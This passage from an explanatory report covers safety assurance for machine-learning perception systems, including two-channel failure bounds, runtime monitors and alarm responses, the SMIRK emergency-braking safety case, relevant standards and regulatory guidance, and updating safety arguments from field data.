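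Let channel A be the complex system, with a probability *p*_A of failing on a random demand. Channel B is "possibly perfect". It either has no fault that could ever cause a critical failure or has at least one, and *p*_B is the probability that it has one. The bound follows in four steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B fail on the same demand.
2. If B is perfect, this cannot happen.
3. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does.
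4. The system can then fail only when A fails and B is imperfect. Imperfection is a permanent property of B and does not vary between demands, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on this one.

The two probabilities therefore multiply:

P(system fails) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

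In practice, nobody knows *p*_A and *p*_B exactly, and a reason to doubt one channel can also be a reason to doubt the other. For example, if A fails a test because the engineers misunderstood a safety requirement, they may have made the same mistake when they designed B. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into one term, *C*, the probability of a fault that defeats both channels. The bound becomes approximately

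*C* + *P*_A × *P*_B,

where *P*_A and *P*_B are the assessors' own estimates. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for *C*. With the figures above, the bound is then 2 × 10⁻⁵, and improving either channel could at most halve it. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, also stress that the multiplication applies only when channel B is simple enough to be possibly perfect.

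A statistical internal monitor cannot be claimed to be perfect, because tests have shown that such monitors miss errors, and for Littlewood and Rushby a single failure in testing rules out that claim. *p*_B is then 1, and the bound is no better than the network's own failure rate. The monitor may still reduce the risk, but engineers must show this by measuring how many of the network's errors it misses.

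A simple rule has a better chance, since engineers can prove that a short program always raises an alarm above 50 metres. But the channel has to prevent the critical failure, and a program can follow its specification exactly without doing that. For example, an altitude monitor would accept an image taken at 30 metres in which the detector missed a person. It is therefore not a perfect second channel against missed people, though it could be one for the narrower claim that the system never uses the detector's answer above 50 metres. Even this claim depends on the altitude sensor, because the assessment has to include the whole channel.

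A monitor must address collisions directly to count as a second channel against them. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* describes such a monitor for an industrial robot. The monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects, so it doesn't need to recognise people. According to the survey, a similar rule would be too conservative for emergency braking in a car, which should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. Telling the two apart requires a more complex perception system, so the monitor would no longer be simple enough for perfection to be plausible.

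The network's own error rate also limits how low the bound can go. The German Aerospace Center's drone detector missed 13% of the mannequins in images taken inside its ODD. Even if a second channel had a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound would be 0.0013 for each mannequin in an image. Littlewood and Rushby had in mind a complex channel for which engineers could demonstrate a failure rate of around 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴.

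### What the system does after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the system, or a person, can then do something safe in the time that remains. The condition is

time to raise the alarm + time to complete the response < time until harm.

Engineers need the monitor's longest possible running time for this calculation. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times, and even fewer consider the worst case.

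Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres a second is 80 metres from a pedestrian, so it will reach them in 4 seconds. The monitor takes 0.3 seconds to raise an alarm, during which the car covers 6 metres. If the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it stops within another 29 metres, before reaching the pedestrian. If it instead alerts an inattentive driver who needs 5 seconds to take over, it reaches the pedestrian before the driver responds.

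Handover to a person suits gradual changes, such as fog thickening along a road. It also works better when the alarm identifies the problem, as an altitude alarm does. Frequent false alarms make handover less safe because people learn to distrust the alarm.

In degraded operation, the system continues with less speed or fewer functions. Slowing from 20 to 10 metres a second reduces the car's braking distance from 29 metres to 7. Slowing down helps even when the monitor cannot identify what is wrong. Switching to a backup sensor can help only with some causes, such as a faulty camera. If the input contains a kind of object that the network has no label for, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* advises against a response that relies on getting a better answer from the network.

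Stopping is the simplest response to an alarm if the system is safe when stationary, as many industrial robots are. A car that stops on a motorway may cause a collision, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air. An aircraft on approach can abandon the landing and climb away, but only if it has enough fuel, height and engine power. The safety case has to show that the response is safe in each situation where an alarm could occur, including when the alarm is false.

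### The argument for the SMIRK braking system

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case for a machine-learning component, along with its code and data. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that responds to pedestrians on rural roads. It runs in a simulator, and the researchers warn against using it in a real vehicle.

In SMIRK, a radar tracks objects ahead of the car and estimates the time to collision. When that time falls below 4 seconds, a YOLO detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A monitor called a safety cage checks whether the input resembles the training data. According to Hodge and colleagues, this monitor uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar images best, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar one. Because the autoencoder works on the image,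 SMIRK's monitor is an input monitor.

The main safety requirement is that SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards:

- SMIRK might miss a pedestrian. The severity is very high, but the driver can still brake.
- SMIRK might brake for a "ghost", such as a traffic cone that the detector mistakes for a person. This could also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it.

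To meet the "if" part of the requirement, the detector must identify pedestrians whenever the radar indicates less than 4 seconds to collision. For the "only if" part, the component must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data, and the monitor supports this second claim.

A rejection by the monitor therefore means that the car does not brake. If the monitor mistakes a real pedestrian for an unfamiliar object, SMIRK fails to protect that person. A false alarm from a monitor on a landing system reduces the system's availability, but in SMIRK it can cause the more severe of the two hazards, so a stricter monitor would not necessarily make SMIRK safer.

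The performance requirements apply to the pedestrian recognition component, which includes the detector and the monitor. The component may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and its rate of false detections per image may not exceed 0.1% within 80 metres. In 99% of five-frame sequences, it may miss a pedestrian in at most one frame. Setting limits for the pair is sensible because engineers can then test them together without assuming that they fail independently.

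The limit on false detections is less strict than it looks. At ten frames a second, an object on a collision course appears in 40 frames during the last 4 seconds. If false detections occurred independently in 0.1% of frames and a single one triggered the brakes, the chance of ghost braking would be about 4% for each such object.

Borg and colleagues support the argument with 34 documents, datasets and other items. These include formal inspections of the requirements and the data specification, tests on images not used in training, and simulated drives over a systematic grid of scenarios. The researchers consider this evidence sufficient for SMIRK's very limited ODD. Three gaps would matter if engineers used the same argument for a real car.

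The requirement on the monitor covers only false detections that look unfamiliar. A life-size cardboard figure of a person might closely resemble the training data, so the monitor could accept it without violating its requirement. Meeting both requirements therefore does not guarantee the original "if and only if". The limit on false detections partly fills this gap, but only for the kinds of objects in the tests.

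Those objects came from the simulator. Borg and colleagues report, as a lesson of the project, that synthetic data particularly limits the validity of negative examples (images without a pedestrian). A claim about rejecting unfamiliar objects depends on these examples, and real roads contain many things that nobody has modelled.

The argument also relies on the radar. Both parts of the component run only after the radar detects an object, so they cannot protect a person the radar misses.

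### What standards and regulators ask for

SMIRK's argument follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021. Its six stages cover the argument's scope, the safety requirements, the data, and the model's training, verification and deployment. In the deployment stage, engineers integrate the model, test it in the ODD and log its erroneous behaviour. Hodge and colleagues also include monitor design and a strategy for responding to alarms in this stage. AMLAS is voluntary guidance, and following it does not certify a product.

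ISO 21448 deals with the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera and an undamaged network fail to detect a pedestrian, but not deliberate attacks. The standard's term for the underlying weakness is "functional insufficiency". The standard was still a draft when Borg and colleagues did their work, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2022. Manufacturers have to test known hazardous scenarios, look for unknown ones and modify the system if the remaining risk is unreasonable, for example by adding a monitor. They should also watch for new hazards once the vehicles are on the road.

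ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies these ideas to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It calls for an assurance argument and covers measures to keep the system safe during operation. A PAS, or publicly available specification, requires less formal agreement than a full ISO standard.

In a 2024 concept paper, which is guidance rather than regulation, EASA asks aviation applicants to monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution, and to record data for assessing safety in service. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal for formal specifications on AI trustworthiness, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, for consultation. The proposal creates no obligations until EASA adopts a final text.

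Under these documents, including a monitor is not enough to earn credit in a safety case. Borg and colleagues found that standards such as ISO 21448 set high-level requirements but leave each organisation to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. A manufacturer would therefore have to justify its own limit on missed errors. Schotschneider and colleagues write that a runtime monitor can complement rigorous testing before deployment but cannot replace it.

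### Updating the argument from field data

A safety case written before deployment contains estimates that later experience may contradict. Engineers can gather this experience safely by running the network in shadow mode, in which it processes real camera images but does not control the vehicle. They then need a way to revise the safety case's claims based on the network's successes and failures.

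Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose to keep a separate claim for each situation in the ODD, such as "clear day" or "rainy night". For each situation, the method counts successes *r* and failures *s* and calculates

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

estimated success rate = belief + *a* × uncertainty,

where *a* is the success rate that engineers assume before they have any data, here 0.5. As the counts grow, the uncertainty shrinks and the assumption matters less. The researchers tested this with a YOLOv12 detector on labelled driving images from the BDD100K dataset, counting each person as one trial.

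| Conditions | People detected | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The poor performance in fog barely affects the overall figure because only 22 of the 24,650 people appeared in a foggy dawn or dusk. Herd and colleagues' own figures suggest that recall in these conditions is inadequate, although they treat it as a case where recall looks adequate but there is too little evidence. If the 22 cases are independent, the recall has a 95% chance of lying between roughly 0.10 and 0.44, well below the overall figure. If several of these people appeared in the same image, the evidence is weaker, but it still gives engineers no reason to call the recall adequate. They could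 exclude these conditions from the ODD until they have improved the detector.

The method also has to identify which situation the vehicle is in. When the situation is uncertain, the method divides each observation among the possible situations by probability. If it assigns a probability of 0.8 to rain and 0.2 to dry weather, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

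Misidentifying the situation can be serious where data are scarce. Herd and colleagues simulated such errors by moving clear-day observations into the foggy category. Their formulas imply that moving 1% of the clear-day observations, about 42 people, would raise the estimated recall in fog from 0.25 to 0.51 and reduce the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030. This conflicts with their conclusion that such errors mainly make the situations harder to distinguish, without creating false confidence. A monitor that misidentifies the weather can therefore corrupt the evidence in the safety case as well as miss an alarm.

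Dividing the ODD more finely makes each claim more specific but leaves less data to support it. Ten conditions with three levels each would produce 59,049 situations, most with no observations. The shortage is worse for claims about a monitor, because only the network's errors count as trials. Showing that a monitor catches 99% of the network's errors in fog would take about 300 such errors, all of them caught, so the 17 people the network missed in fog would be far too few.

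Engineers also need correct labels for field data, which BDD100K supplied in this test. They can't rely on a monitor's alarms instead, because the monitor misses some errors. If a network is wrong on 2% of images and its monitor catches 40% of those errors, engineers who examine only the images that raised an alarm will find errors in 0.8% of all images and might underestimate the network's error rate. They also have to label a random sample of the images that the monitor accepted. After retraining the network, they need new evidence, because the old counts describe the previous version's errors.

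Herd and colleagues tested their method on a single component and left combining several components for future work. Few organisations appear to have built the whole process. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of how developers monitor and audit machine-learning systems in use. They found that existing tools rarely connect signals from a running system to the evidence an auditor would check, and that many studies describe prototypes without testing them in realistic operation. The reviewers often disagreed at first about which studies to include, so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set. The studies also cover many industries besides transport, and safety engineers in aviation or car manufacturing may have unpublished procedures.
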